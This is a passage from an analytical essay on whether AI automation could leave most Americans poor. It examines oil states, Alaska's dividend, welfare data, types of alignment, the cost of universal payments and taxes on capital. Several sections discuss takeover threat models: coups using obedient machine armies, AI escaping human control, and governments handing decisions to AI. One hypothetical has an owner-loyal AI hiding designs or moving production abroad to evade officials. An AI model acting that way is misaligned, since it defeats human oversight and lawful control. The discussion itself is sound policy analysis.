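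Equatorial Guinea is a small African country where oil wealth has done far less for most people. Teodoro Obiang has ruled it since seizing power in 1979, and it became a major oil producer in the 1990s. A household survey in 2006 found that about three quarters of the population was poor, although output was around $10,000 per person. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would have taken about a tenth of output. In this case the low cost of ending poverty was not enough to make the ruler do it. (Angola relied on oil even more heavily than Qatar in the 1990s, according to Ross, and most Angolans were poor. But it was also fighting a civil war until 2002, so it is a less clear example.)

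Neither votes nor useful work can explain why Qataris are so much better off than Equatorial Guineans. Part of the reason must be that Qatar's output per citizen is roughly 60 times as high. A ruler with that much money can make everyone comfortable and still be extremely rich. An optimist could reasonably say that a fully automated America would be closer to Qatar in output per citizen. But the comparison covers only two countries, which also differ in history, neighbours and their rulers' need for allies.

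In 2011 Iran's government began a cash transfer to its people worth 29 percent of the median family's income, to soften the effect of cutting fuel subsidies. Berman (2018) reports that inflation soon eroded its value. An autocrat can reduce such a payment just by leaving the amount unchanged while prices rise.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. It saves much of its oil income in a public fund and uses the returns to help fund government services rather than pay individual dividends. Oil has made Norwegians richer without making their government noticeably less democratic. But the government still depends on people working and paying taxes for much of its revenue, so Norway's experience doesn't show how a democracy would behave if it didn't need their work or taxes.

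Alaska's government depends much less on its residents' work. The state has no personal income tax or state sales tax. More than 60 percent of its general budget comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, and roughly 30 percent comes directly from oil, according to the Juneau Independent. Alaska still holds competitive elections. That is encouraging, but Alaska is a special case because a governor who tried to cancel an election would face federal courts and a federal government that depends on taxpayers in the other 49 states. Federal money also pays for about a third of the state's operating budget.

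Since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident an equal dividend each year. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that these payments have reduced the number of Alaskans in poverty by 20 to 40 percent. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, the poverty rate is less than 22 percent with the dividend and would be 28 percent without it. The effect has weakened since 2000 because the dividend has not kept up with inflation.

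Until 2016 a formula set the amount of Alaska's dividend. That year, facing a large budget shortfall, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Opponents sued, but the state's highest court ruled that the dividend must compete for money every year like any other programme, according to *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017). The formula is still in the law, but legislators don't have to follow it, according to Chilkat Valley News, a local paper.

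The dividend in 2025 was $1,000, the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. In 2026 residents received the same amount plus $200 for energy costs. The formula in state law would have given them about $3,800, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget*. A decade after the first cut, Alaskans were getting less than a third of the formula amount, even though all of them stood to receive the dividend and nearly all the adults could vote.

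At $3,800 per person, the dividend would have cost about $2.6 billion, slightly more than the state spends on its education and health departments combined. Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider the formula unaffordable. The money they withheld helped to pay for services that many voters also wanted, rather than going to a few rich owners.

But the choice favoured richer residents. Withholding $2,600 per person costs a family of four $10,400, whether it earns $20,000 or $500,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would have taken much more from the richer family. Research reported in the Anchorage Daily News article *New UAA research shows impact of PFD on poverty rates in Alaska* (2016) suggested that each $1,000 cut would push another 12,000 to 15,000 Alaskans below the poverty line.

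Votes did have some effect. According to Chilkat Valley News, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years since 2020. Voters would presumably fight harder for a payment that provided most of their income. Most Alaskan families now live mainly on wages, and many would rather lose part of a dividend than pay a new tax on those wages. People without wages would have less reason to accept that trade. Still, neither the formula nor the court protected Alaska's dividend, which is a reason for caution about relying on a public fund to secure people's income after automation.

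### People in democracies who don't work

Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, thinks rich democracies already know how to look after people without jobs. In *AI could destroy the labor market*, a 2026 article for the online magazine The Argument, he says that well-established social-democratic policies would deal perfectly well with AI's effects on income distribution.

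The case for this view rests on how many people already don't work. People's Policy Project's *The Simple Math of Poverty* (2025), also by Bruenig, reports that about 48 percent of Americans do no paid work in a given year. One of Bruenig's jobs reports puts the employed at 47.5 percent of the whole population, so non-workers are a slight majority at any one moment. Children and elderly people make up nearly three quarters of those who don't work during the year, and disabled people and students bring the total to 86 percent. Markets pay only workers and owners, so everyone else needs another source of income, which countries with low poverty provide through pensions, child benefits and similar payments.

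But many of these non-workers live on someone else's wages. Only 16 percent of Americans are in families where nobody works. The other non-workers live with at least one worker, and taxes on workers pay for much of what the government provides. If paid hours fell by 97 percent, nearly everyone could be in a family where nobody works, and the money would have to come from the owners of machines. Bruenig's figures show that a rich country can support many people who don't work, but not that it would if there were hardly any workers to pay for them.

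Bruenig's figures also fit Leicht's point that people support benefits they can imagine needing. People's Policy Project finds that only 41 percent of Americans who were poor in 2018 had also been poor the year before. Of the newly poor, 37 percent had been in the middle fifth of incomes or higher.

### A century of growing social spending

Support for people outside work has grown greatly. In developed countries, public spending on pensions, health care, disability, families and unemployment has risen from single-digit percentages of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent now, according to Barnett and colleagues. In the United States, transfer payments alone rose from 6 percent of output in 1960 to about 15 percent half a century later, according to ACM Ubiquity's *My Robot Wants Your Job*.

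The trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments help only people they need. But during the same century, more people gained the vote, populations aged, and workers became more productive and better organised. Any of these changes could have increased social spending, and full automation would reverse the gains in workers' productivity and organisation. In the United States, much of the growth also went to pensions and health care. Dynan and colleagues found that other federal benefits have shown no trend relative to output for six decades. The record is better evidence that the old and the sick would receive generous help than that everybody would.

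Barnett and colleagues also draw on the history of child labour, in which children lost most of their economic value and became much better off. Farm children once started helping as young as five, because their families could not afford to let them do nothing. Reapers, steel ploughs and factory machines then made families richer and children's work less necessary. Parents stopped sending them to work, governments built schools and banned most child labour, and people came to think of childhood as a time for learning and play.

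Children did well after machines made their work unnecessary, even though they couldn't vote. But they had parents who loved them and whose wages were rising. They were also going to become workers, and employers gained from having a workforce that could read. A 45-year-old accountant whose job no longer exists has no future work to offer an employer. To do as well as children did, adults would need someone who cared about them and could pay for them, and for most people that would have to be the government.

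### Whether pensioners are a special case

Pensioners are the largest group of adults who live well without working. A sceptic can reply that they are weak evidence about life after automation, because they vote, most of them worked for decades, and the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day. Other groups help to show which of these reasons matter.

Having worked clearly affects how much government support a person receives. An American who has been too disabled to work since birth can receive at most about $12,000 a year from Supplemental Security Income, the federal programme for poor people who are elderly or disabled. That is about half the average Social Security retirement benefit, but it is well above zero, even though the recipient may never have paid any tax on wages.

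Voting matters less than one might expect. The table shows how many of the people in each group who would otherwise have been poor in 2017 government benefits and tax credits lifted out of poverty. The figures for elderly people and children come from Greenstein (2024), *The austere US safety net for poor, non-elderly adults*, and the others from Brookings (2024).

| Group | Share lifted out of poverty | Old enough to vote? |
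|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 69% | Yes |
| Disabled people | 60% | Mostly |
| Children | 44% | No |
| Non-disabled working-age adults without dependent children | about 8% | Yes |

Children do worse than pensioners, as one would expect if votes mattered. But the adults in the last row do far worse than children, even though they are neither few nor powerless. Greenstein counts nearly 106 million Americans between 18 and 64 who were not raising children and did not receive federal disability benefits.

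The usual explanation is that voters expect these adults to support themselves. About half of those on low incomes had jobs in March 2023, according to Brookings. *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo*, from the conservative think tank AEI, reports broad public support for requiring people to work, or prepare for work, in return for benefits. In a 2026 poll that Bruenig cites, 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and 17 percent preferred direct income support.

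This may be the most worrying evidence for the median American. After near-complete automation, tens of millions of people would join the group that the United States now helps least. A 2025 law, for example, requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. If voters kept such rules after most jobs had gone, people could lose benefits because they couldn't find work.

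Voters might change their minds once it was obvious that nobody could find a job, as they did during the pandemic. In March 2020, as businesses closed, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and sent cash to most households. Few people blamed waiters for being out of work when restaurants were shut. But the extra $600 expired after four months, and people expected the waiters to go back to work. Automation might also remove jobs so gradually that, for years, many voters would still know people who had found work and would wonder why others had not.

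### People who have neither votes nor economic weight

Recipients of foreign aid can't vote in the country that pays them, and that country rarely needs their work. The United States spent about $70 billion on foreign aid in the 2023 financial year, roughly 1.2 percent of federal spending. About $40 billion of it went through the US Agency for International Development (USAID). In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had cancelled 83 percent of the agency's programmes. Closing the whole agency could save at most about 0.7 percent of the federal budget.

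Leicht cites these cuts as a warning in *AI & Jobs*, but why the aid lasted so long also needs explaining. Presidents of both parties had funded USAID since 1961, although its recipients had no votes. Some of the motive was self-interest, because aid won allies during the Cold War, but much of the money went to fighting diseases that posed little danger to Americans. Aid given out of goodwill kept people alive for decades before one administration withdrew most of the support in a few weeks.

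Aid was also small per person. Even if all $70 billion had gone to the roughly 700 million people in the world's poorest countries, they would have received $100 each. The average American household in the middle fifth received more than $22,000 in government benefits in 2021. If the median American after automation depended on the kind of goodwill that supported foreign aid, the payments would be unreliable and far too small to replace a wage.

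Americans would probably treat one another better than they treat strangers abroad. Most voters will never meet someone who relied on USAID, but after automation they would know many people without jobs and would often be jobless themselves. The aid cuts are therefore a better guide to how people would fare if they lost their political rights than to how a working democracy would treat its own citizens.

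### Votes, citizenship or productive value

The cases can be set side by side to see which explanation fits them best:

| Group | Does the economy need their work? | Do they have an effective vote? | Are they citizens of the country that pays? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatari citizens | Little of it | No | Yes | Very generous |
| Migrants in Qatar | Yes | No | No | Little beyond low pay |
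| Equatorial Guineans | Little of it | No | Yes | Very little |
| American pensioners | No | Yes | Mostly | Fairly generous |
| American children | Not yet | No, but their parents do | Mostly | Moderate |
| Childless, non-disabled American adults | Yes, if they can find a job | Yes | Mostly | Little |
| Recipients of US aid | Rarely | No | No | Very little, and easily cut |

Productive value is the worst predictor of which groups receive support. Migrants do nearly all the work in Qatar but get few benefits, while American pensioners get large benefits and do hardly any work. But the American cases can't refute the bargaining-power argument, because pensioners and children belong to the same families as workers whom the government needs. Qatar is harder to explain with the argument, unless its rulers need citizens' loyalty more than their labour.

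Citizenship better explains why Qatar treats its own people so differently from its migrants, and why American aid was so much smaller than American pensions. But Equatorial Guineans are citizens too, so being a citizen of a rich state doesn't secure a share of its wealth if the ruler doesn't want to give one and has no reason to fear the people who go without.

Votes help to explain why some support lasts. American politicians rarely dare to cut pensions, and Alaska's politicians pay larger dividends in election years. But votes don't determine how much people receive. The childless adults in the table receive little, though they could form a huge voting bloc, and Alaskans let their dividend fall more than two thirds below the amount set by the formula. American voters seem most generous to fellow citizens they don't expect to work. Near-complete automation could eventually put almost everyone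 in that category, if voters accepted that the jobs were gone.

The median American would therefore start with citizenship and a vote, two advantages that aid recipients lack. Alaska offers some evidence that elections can survive when a government hardly needs its residents' taxes. No country has yet tested whether elections would survive if its government didn't need anyone's work.

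## Whether aligned AI could leave most people poor

An AI is aligned if it does what a given person or group intends. If alignment research succeeds, AIs won't act against the people who instruct them. Everyone else could still be poor, because those instructing the AIs might not care about them.

### Whose intentions the AI follows

In *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023), dr_s, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes an AI whose behaviour nobody can determine from one that faithfully carries out a bad plan. The plan might come from an authoritarian state, a company that mainly wants profit, an ideologue who thinks everyone should live by the same values, or someone who means well but overlooks something important. Of the five creators dr_s describes, only a well-meaning person who also gets the rules right brings about a clearly good result.

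If every AI followed its owner, a 45-year-old former payroll clerk with no wage, savings or family to support her would get only what owners chose to give her and what the government managed to tax from them. Better alignment would make things worse for her if the owners were selfish. A human guard might let her take bread from a warehouse, and a human accountant might report an employer who hid income from the tax office, but a perfectly obedient machine would do neither.

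If AI follows the instructions of any paying customer, the clerk needs money to hire it, though she might not need much. With a benefit of $1,000 a month, she could perhaps get the equivalent of a good lawyer, a doctor and a financial adviser for a few dollars. If she had no income, she would have to rely on free services. These might give her excellent advice, but she would still have no money for rent.

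If AI followed the law, the clerk's income would depend on the law and on who could change it. The AI would pay her every benefit she was entitled to and would refuse to help a president cancel an election, but it would also enforce the rules that exclude her. If she needed Medicaid and had to meet its work requirement, there would be no sympathetic caseworker to overlook a missing form.

The clerk would do best if AI served everyone's interests, because a meal matters far more to her than another yacht does to an owner. But the AI would need authority over enough food and housing to help her. If it worked for a company whose owner could switch it off, it might only be able to recommend that the owner share.

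An aligned AI that does whatever is best for the world, even when its users ask for something else, is probably the least likely kind to come first. Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole. Herd also thinks an AI that follows instructions is easier to build, partly because its operators can correct mistakes as they go. Customers would often choose obedience too, since few people would pay for an assistant that ignored their requests.

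Real systems would probably combine these types, for example by following customers' instructions within limits set by the developer and the law. But none of the first three types guarantees the clerk an income unless an owner, a donor or a government decides to provide one.

### The exchange between dr_s and Paul Christiano

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to dr_s in April 2023 that customers' choices could protect people from selfish AI companies. Google might build an AI that did only what Google wanted, but a competitor could sell one that did what the customer wanted, and customers would buy that one. Christiano thought it more reliable to make sure somebody built the good product than to try to stop everyone from building the bad one.

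dr_s answered that AGI would remove a limit on power that earlier technologies had left in place. Someone who wants to do anything on a large scale has needed other people, who have their own interests and have to be persuaded. An army with spears or guns can mutiny if its soldiers lose faith in the cause, but an army of aligned machines can't. dr_s also suspected that technology had improved most people's lives largely because industry needed them as workers and customers.

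In *The benevolence of the butcher*, dr_s expanded this answer into the argument that AI owners could trade with one another and ignore everyone else. dr_s assumed that AI stays at roughly human ability, so that its owners can control it. Christiano agreed that human labour would eventually have almost no economic value but didn't think people would have to rely on owners' kindness, because governments could own the machines or tax them. Governments collect taxes by threatening force, and in a democracy voters decide how to use that force.

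The two then argued about whether owners could defeat the government. Christiano pointed out that governments have the right and a strong motive to stop rich people from building private armies. He said the federal government would get involved if Elon Musk started building thousands of automated tanks. Another commenter replied that conspirators now have to recruit many people in secret, any of whom might inform the police, and that they would not run this risk with a machine army. The commenter was less worried about companies than about generals or a head of state using an army that the government had already automated.

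Christiano accepted that coups would become easier if they needed fewer people. Aligned AI could make it much easier to build an army that answers to one person, but also easier to build one that reliably obeys the law. Whether voters would keep control therefore depends partly on what governments require of military AI before they replace soldiers with it.

dr_s thought that most people would lose out whichever powerful group won. Nobody would need them or have reason to fear them, so owners could use lobbying and ordinary politics to reduce their share gradually. Owners would risk very little by doing this, whereas workers who start a revolution today risk their lives for a result that might be worse than what they have.

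Christiano objected that this argument would also predict the downfall of today's owners. A shareholder has a legal claim to part of a factory and depends on police and courts to enforce it. The people who run the factory could do without the shareholder, yet shareholders have kept their property for generations. Systems of power can last even when they poorly reflect who is physically needed. Christiano therefore doubted that labour's 60 percent share of income was the main reason American democracy survives.

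This is a good reply to the claim that unneeded people inevitably lose everything, but it is less reassuring about the clerk's income. Shareholders keep their property partly because taking it would be dangerous and disruptive, and dr_s is right that obedient machines could reduce the danger to whoever commanded them. The clerk also has less to protect than a shareholder, because she has a vote but no existing claim on the machines' output.

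Competition between AI companies doesn't help people who can't pay, because the companies have no commercial reason to serve them. Christiano didn't claim that it would. In the same comment where he defended taxation, he warned that the present way of taxing capital gains would probably raise little money, and that median income could fall far below average income if governments didn't fix this.

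### What it would cost to support everyone

Paying $50,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost $17 trillion. Children would be paid too, so an average household would receive about $127,000, well above the $95,000 that a household in the middle fifth has now. The table compares this with a payment of $16,000, roughly the official poverty line for a person living alone. Current output is $30 trillion, as in the earlier projections.

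| Output relative to today | Cost of $50,000 each | Cost of $16,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 57% of output | 18% of output |
| 10 times | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 100 times | 0.57% | 0.18% |

At today's output, no government could afford the larger payment along with its other spending. At ten times today's output, the payment would take about the same share of the economy as payroll taxes do now. At a hundred times, owners could give everyone in the country a comfortable income and still keep more than 99 percent of output for themselves or for new machines.

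Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) tries to reassure people who fear joining a "permanent underclass" after AGI. Alexander thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to own everything, but expects other people to be fine even if they do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. Alexander jokes that if people like Amodei end up owning galaxies, the worst outcome for anyone else is owning a moon in one of them.

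At ten times today's output, a 10 percent pledge would be just enough if every owner took it. If owners reinvest 40 percent of output and receive the rest as income, as in the earlier projections, a tenth of that income would be $18 trillion a year. At a hundred times today's output, the pledge would be enough even if only owners with about a tenth of the income took it and the rest gave nothing.

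But donors might not give the money to Americans. Amodei's pledge is to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give where their money will do the most good, and many of the world's poorest people live outside the United States. $18 trillion shared among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people is only about $2,200 each. In the hundredfold economy, each person would get $22,000 if every owner gave a tenth. American voters could insist that tax money go mainly to Americans, but they couldn't do the same for voluntary gifts.

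### Whether scarce land and energy change the answer

Even if output grew a hundredfold, the supply of land would stay fixed. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a lecture for a general audience, Anton Korinek says that land was the bottleneck for most of history and people were disposable. The Industrial Revolution made people the bottleneck, and AI could reverse this by making labour easy to reproduce. Fixed land could then push down wages, as Barnett argues, and it could also make it more expensive to support people who have no wages.

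Suppose the clerk receives $50,000 a year and pays $15,000 in rent, $5,000 for the land under her home and $10,000 for the building. If output rises tenfold and land keeps the same share of income, that land will cost about $50,000 a year, as much as she receives. She could move somewhere cheaper or live in a taller building, but she would still need some space, and farmers would need land to grow her food.

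It could still be possible to support everyone. Owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of global income, according to the estimate Trammell and Patel use. Suppose Americans without other income needed a fifth of the country's natural resources, measured by value, for housing and food. Providing those resources would take 1 percent of output, whether the economy was ten or a hundred times as large as now. If scarcity raised the owners' share of income from 5 to 50 percent, providing the same fifth would take 10 percent of output.

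The cost of manufactured goods would become trivial as the economy grew, but the cost of land might not. At a hundred times today's output, 1 percent for natural resources would exceed the 0.57 percent in the table. A society could still afford that, but the owners would be giving up resources they could use themselves. For example, a field that feeds people could instead hold solar panels or a data centre.

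Energy supply is easier to expand. American homes now use about a fifth of the country's energy. If production grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2 percent of the total, and people could buy it cheaply as long as new power plants kept up with the machines' demand. If a lack of land or permits held back construction, households would compete with data centres for electricity, and a fixed payment might not cover the bill.

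The cost of supporting people in comfort therefore wouldn't fall to 0.57 percent of output. In a very rich economy, it might be 1 or 2 percent if resources keep their present share of income, and over 10 percent if they become the main thing people and machines compete for. The payments would also have to rise with rents and energy prices, or recipients would become poorer while the official average price level barely changed.

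### Being able to pay and choosing to

The low cost makes support more likely, but people often don't give even when it costs them little, as the American aid cuts showed. *Against the Permanent Underclass*, a LessWrong post about whether savings would protect people after AGI, rejects the idea that Elon Musk will give everyone a high income out of kindness. It quotes another writer who sees no compelling reason for things to change just because wealth grows another tenfold or hundredfold.

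That is too pessimistic if it means cost never matters. Social spending has taken a growing share of output as countries became richer, and a donor who would refuse to give away half of a fortune might give away 1 percent. But people don't automatically give away a larger share of their income as they become richer, so owners who gave nothing might still give nothing after their wealth had grown a hundredfold. dr_s expects some AI companies to share voluntarily, just as some employers now pay more than they have to, but thinks they will be exceptions unless something rewards sharing.

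A few generous owners could be enough to keep most people out of poverty if the economy were large and had many owners. At a hundred times today's output, an owner who received 1 percent of it could give every American $50,000 a year with 57 percent of that income. If 50 such owners each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would is 92 percent. But their decisions might not be independent. If they shared a political outlook or feared falling behind one another, they might all refuse. The other owners could also use their influence to stop a generous one.

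Concentrated ownership has the opposite problem. A single owner would have to give up only 0.57 percent of output, so a moderately kind owner would probably do it. But if the owner were unkind, or died and left everything to an unkind heir, nobody else would have the means to help.

Governments can avoid some of these problems because they don't need each owner's consent. If 51 percent of voters want a tax, the other 49 percent have to pay it too. Voters also have a selfish reason to support payments they will receive. Christiano and dr_s therefore disagree mainly about whether voters would still control a government that no longer needed them. If they did, even modest self-interest and goodwill would be enough to prevent extreme poverty in an economy ten times as rich as today's.

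### Poor compared with what?

People who disagree about whether AI would leave most Americans poor are sometimes talking about different things. A person is in absolute poverty if they can't afford necessities such as food, housing and medicine. They are in relative poverty if they have much less than others in the same society. They are dependent if their income lasts only as long as someone else chooses to provide it. A person could be dependent with an income of $1 million a year, or be in absolute poverty while owning a small farm that nobody could take away.

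The abundance calculation is mostly about absolute poverty. If the clerk received $50,000 and rent didn't use it up, she would have enough to live on. But in an economy a hundred times as large, average output per person would be about $8.8 million, or about 176 times what she received. She couldn't compete with owners for land, or for anything else that machines couldn't make more of.

The usual poverty statistics might not show a wide income gap between a few owners and everyone else. Many researchers count someone as relatively poor if their income is less than half the median. If nearly everyone received the same $50,000 and a few owners received millions, the median would be $50,000, and no one who received that payment would count as relatively poor, however much the owners made.

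*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, another LessWrong post, argues that relative poverty would matter even if everyone were rich by today's standards. It responds to *AI 2040: Plan A*, an optimistic scenario in which people can sell their claims to resources in space, and those who were rich before AGI end up owning far more of space. Extra years of life might not lose value the way extra mansions do. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so if people could turn energy into ever longer lives, the owner of one galaxy might live only a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand.

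The space example depends on technology that would let people live for as long as they had energy, but a simpler example doesn't. According to the post, some people in rich countries still die because they can't afford medicine or a home, even though they are much richer than most people were 500 years ago. If a future treatment added 20 years of life but required something scarce, a person with $50,000 might be unable to buy it, and would lose those years because they were poor relative to others.

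Dependence would remain even if the gap in income were small. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine says the essay's main concern is what happens to human agency and the possibility of social change, not inequality between people. A generous payment does little to protect either if recipients can't influence whether it continues.

How likely each kind of poverty would be depends on whom the AI follows:

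| AI follows | Absolute poverty | Relative poverty | Whom the clerk depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner | Likely unless owners give or pay taxes | Very likely | Owners, or a government that can tax them |
| Any paying customer | Likely without a transfer, but a small income buys a lot of help | Likely | Whoever provides her income |
| The law | Unlikely if the law grants a benefit that keeps up with rents | Depends on how the law taxes wealth | Whoever can change the law |
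| Everyone's interests | Very unlikely if the AI controls enough resources | Depends on how much weight it gives to equality | The AI, and anyone who can alter it |

No version of alignment completely removes people's dependence on others. Workers already depend on employers, and pensioners depend on the government, but workers can look for other employers, and both groups can vote. People would be in a much weaker position if they had only one source of income and no way to replace those who controlled it.

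### Whether the owners would lose control too

Some writers think that owners would be no safer than workers. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* predicts that workers would lose their power to owners, owners would lose theirs to governments, and human officials would finally lose theirs to machines. This could happen even if alignment succeeds, and the step in which owners lose their property requires it to succeed.

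A government at war might want control of a missile factory. If people ran the factory, seizing it might lead the best engineers to leave or work less hard. If aligned machines ran it, the government could replace the shareholders overnight and the machines would keep building missiles. The owners would have legal title but no army to defend it, so the government would have less reason to respect their property than it does now.

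This argument assumes that the machines obey the government in a dispute with their owners. An AI that put its owner first might hide the factory's designs or move production abroad before officials arrived. The argument is therefore stronger if AI follows the state or the law than if it follows its owner.

The last step in the argument is that human leaders are slower than AI systems. Leaders need sleep and understand only part of the information their AI systems have. In a war, a country that waited for its president to wake up might lose to one that let machines respond at once. Governments would therefore keep handing over decisions until their leaders only approved what the machines recommended. The essay expresses doubt that superhuman machines would be content to serve people, but says that people would lose their autonomy even if alignment worked perfectly.

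Competition could plausibly lead governments to delegate military decisions, but they wouldn't necessarily have to delegate decisions about pensions, where an enemy couldn't exploit a short delay. An aligned AI could also intercept a missile without changing who was in charge. The essay makes a better case that officials would lose understanding and practical control than that machines would decide to stop feeding people. In the early stages it describes, the government taxes the machine economy and pays welfare to people without jobs.

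*Against the Permanent Underclass* uses Roman history to reach a similar conclusion about owners. Rich senators bought up small farms, and many free farmers became tenants who couldn't leave the land. But the senators relied on soldiers to protect this arrangement, and military leaders eventually took their place. The post compares those soldiers to AI. If AI escapes human control, money won't matter. If a small group of people gains control of AI, they may seize other rich people's assets to eliminate rivals.

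The comparison with soldiers is weaker if alignment succeeds, because Roman soldiers had ambitions of their own and an aligned machine would not. But rich people could still lose their property to someone with more powerful machines. Their wealth might even make them targets, as it did in Rome when the dictator Sulla had rich opponents killed and took their estates.

A democratic government that seized the owners' property could use the profits to pay the clerk a larger income, but a dictator could keep the profits and leave her worse off. A household with retirement savings would have more to lose, because a government that seized large shareholders' property might also take small savers' property.

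## Ways to secure incomes that do not depend on labour

Even if most Americans wanted the former payroll clerk to have a good income, and the government still had the power to provide one, any scheme would need a source of money that survived the fall in wages. The clerk's income would also depend on who could cancel the scheme and what people like the clerk could do to stop them.

### Replacing taxes on work

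On average, the mostly rich countries of the OECD get about half their tax revenue from labour and 30 percent from consumption, according to an article from The Economist that Mint republished in July 2026. The United States has no national consumption tax and relies even more on labour. Payroll taxes bring in over a third of federal revenue, and the individual income tax brings in about half, most of it from pay. Roughly two thirds of federal revenue therefore comes from work.

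Taxes on pay raise about 11 percent of output. If pay fell by 95 percent and tax rates stayed the same, they would raise less than 1 percent of today's output. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI called for governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits and capital gains, including a tax on automated labour.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on consumption to raise most of the revenue while wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A steady tax on spending doesn't discourage saving, because savers pay the same rate whether they spend now or in ten years. Dynan and colleagues add that such a tax can also fall on wealth that owners built up before Congress acted and haven't yet spent.

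Recipients would pay the tax too. If it took 28 cents of every dollar spent, a $50,000 payment would buy only $36,000 worth of goods, so Congress would have to exempt modest spending or raise the payment. A more serious problem would arise if most output went into building more machines. If owners reinvested 80 percent of output, consumption would be a fifth of it, and raising 17 percent of output, the share the federal government now collects, would take 85 cents of every dollar spent. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would have to tax capital directly at that stage.

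One advantage of a land tax is that owners can't move land abroad or produce less of it. But Trammell and Patel point out that the tax can't exceed the rent, or nobody would want to own the land. Since only about 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, they conclude that taxing them would do little to limit inequality.

A land tax could do more for the median household. If 5 percent of income still went to the owners of land and other natural resources in an economy ten times as large as today's, their rent would come to $112,000 per household, more than a middle-income household has now. At today's output it would be only $11,200, so a land tax couldn't replace wages early in the transition. To raise these amounts, the government would have to take all the rent, including rent from the land under ordinary people's homes. Officials would also have to separate the value of a field from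 the value of its irrigation system.

### Why capital is hard to tax

Trammell and Patel therefore favour high, progressive taxes on capital, but expect them to become harder to collect. Most equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, so investors can move their capital by building the next factory somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. If capital earns 100 percent, it takes no more than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, and some might eventually operate in international waters or in space.

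Governments could prevent this by agreeing on a common tax, but each would be tempted to stay out. Ege Erdil, one of Barnett's co-authors on *Life after work*, advises countries outside the AI supply chain to keep capital taxes low, because low taxes could raise their growth far more than they do today (summarised in Dwarkesh Patel's *The Winning Essays for the Big Questions About AI*). Large countries can now punish a tax haven without much harm to themselves, but a haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow them.

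The United States has an advantage here because it taxes its citizens on income they earn anywhere in the world. An American who builds a factory abroad still owes American tax on the profits, though owning it through a foreign company can reduce or delay the tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes another option, which is to base a company's contribution on how much it sells in the country. A company couldn't avoid that by moving its factory, but if machines mostly made things for other machines, its customers could move too.

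In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend from AI wealth. This could make coordination easier by giving poorer countries a reason to join, but the median American would have to share the money with people who are mostly much poorer.

### Whether capital taxes hurt workers

Albrecht objects that an international agreement would solve only part of the problem. Owners who can't move their capital can still save less and spend more on themselves, so some machines never get built. As long as production still needs workers, fewer machines mean lower wages.

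To see how large this effect could be, suppose an economy has output of 100, workers receive two thirds of it, and capital does not depreciate. Suppose also that savers require the same after-tax return whether or not capital income is taxed. With a 20 percent tax on capital income, machines must then earn 25 percent more before tax. Investors let the stock of machines shrink until the rest are scarce enough to earn this. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, the stock shrinks by 28 percent.

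| | No tax | 20% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 89.4 |
| Wages | 66.7 | 59.6 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 6.0 |
| Wages plus revenue | 66.7 | 65.6 |

A tax on machines leaves workers slightly worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Albrecht argues that AI would increase this loss, because the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the stock of machines shrinks when the government taxes it.

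The example assumes that savers won't accept any fall in their return, which is extreme, and the adjustment could take decades. But it is a good reason not to bring in a heavy capital tax while most people still live on wages. (Taxes on land rents or unusually high profits would do less damage, because investors would have built the machines anyway.)

The objection is much weaker once wages have nearly disappeared. A capital tax would then slow growth, as Trammell and Patel accept, but the clerk has no wage to lose. Suppose output would grow by 18 percent a year without a tax, and by 12 percent with a tax that paid out a tenth of output in equal shares. After ten years the taxed economy would be about 40 percent smaller than the untaxed one, but the clerk's household would receive about $70,000 a year from the tax instead of nothing.

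Trammell and Patel also suggest taxing large inheritances more heavily than other capital. People would have spent about half of the money they leave behind if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than taxing other capital would.

### Payments, shares and compute

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals for what people should receive by how much control each gives them over the machines. A basic income gives the least, because people can influence companies only by voting in elections. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares on the public's behalf. Under universal basic capital, people own shares themselves.

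| Proposal | What pays for it | Who could cancel it | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxes | Congress and the president, by an ordinary law | Vote |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Returns on shares the government owns | Congress and the president, by redirecting the money | Vote |
| Universal basic capital | Dividends on shares people own | Congress, though it might owe compensation, or companies that stop paying dividends | Vote in elections and as shareholders, and sue |
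| Universal basic compute | A share of data-centre capacity | Congress, or whoever runs the data centres | Use the compute, rent it out or withhold it |

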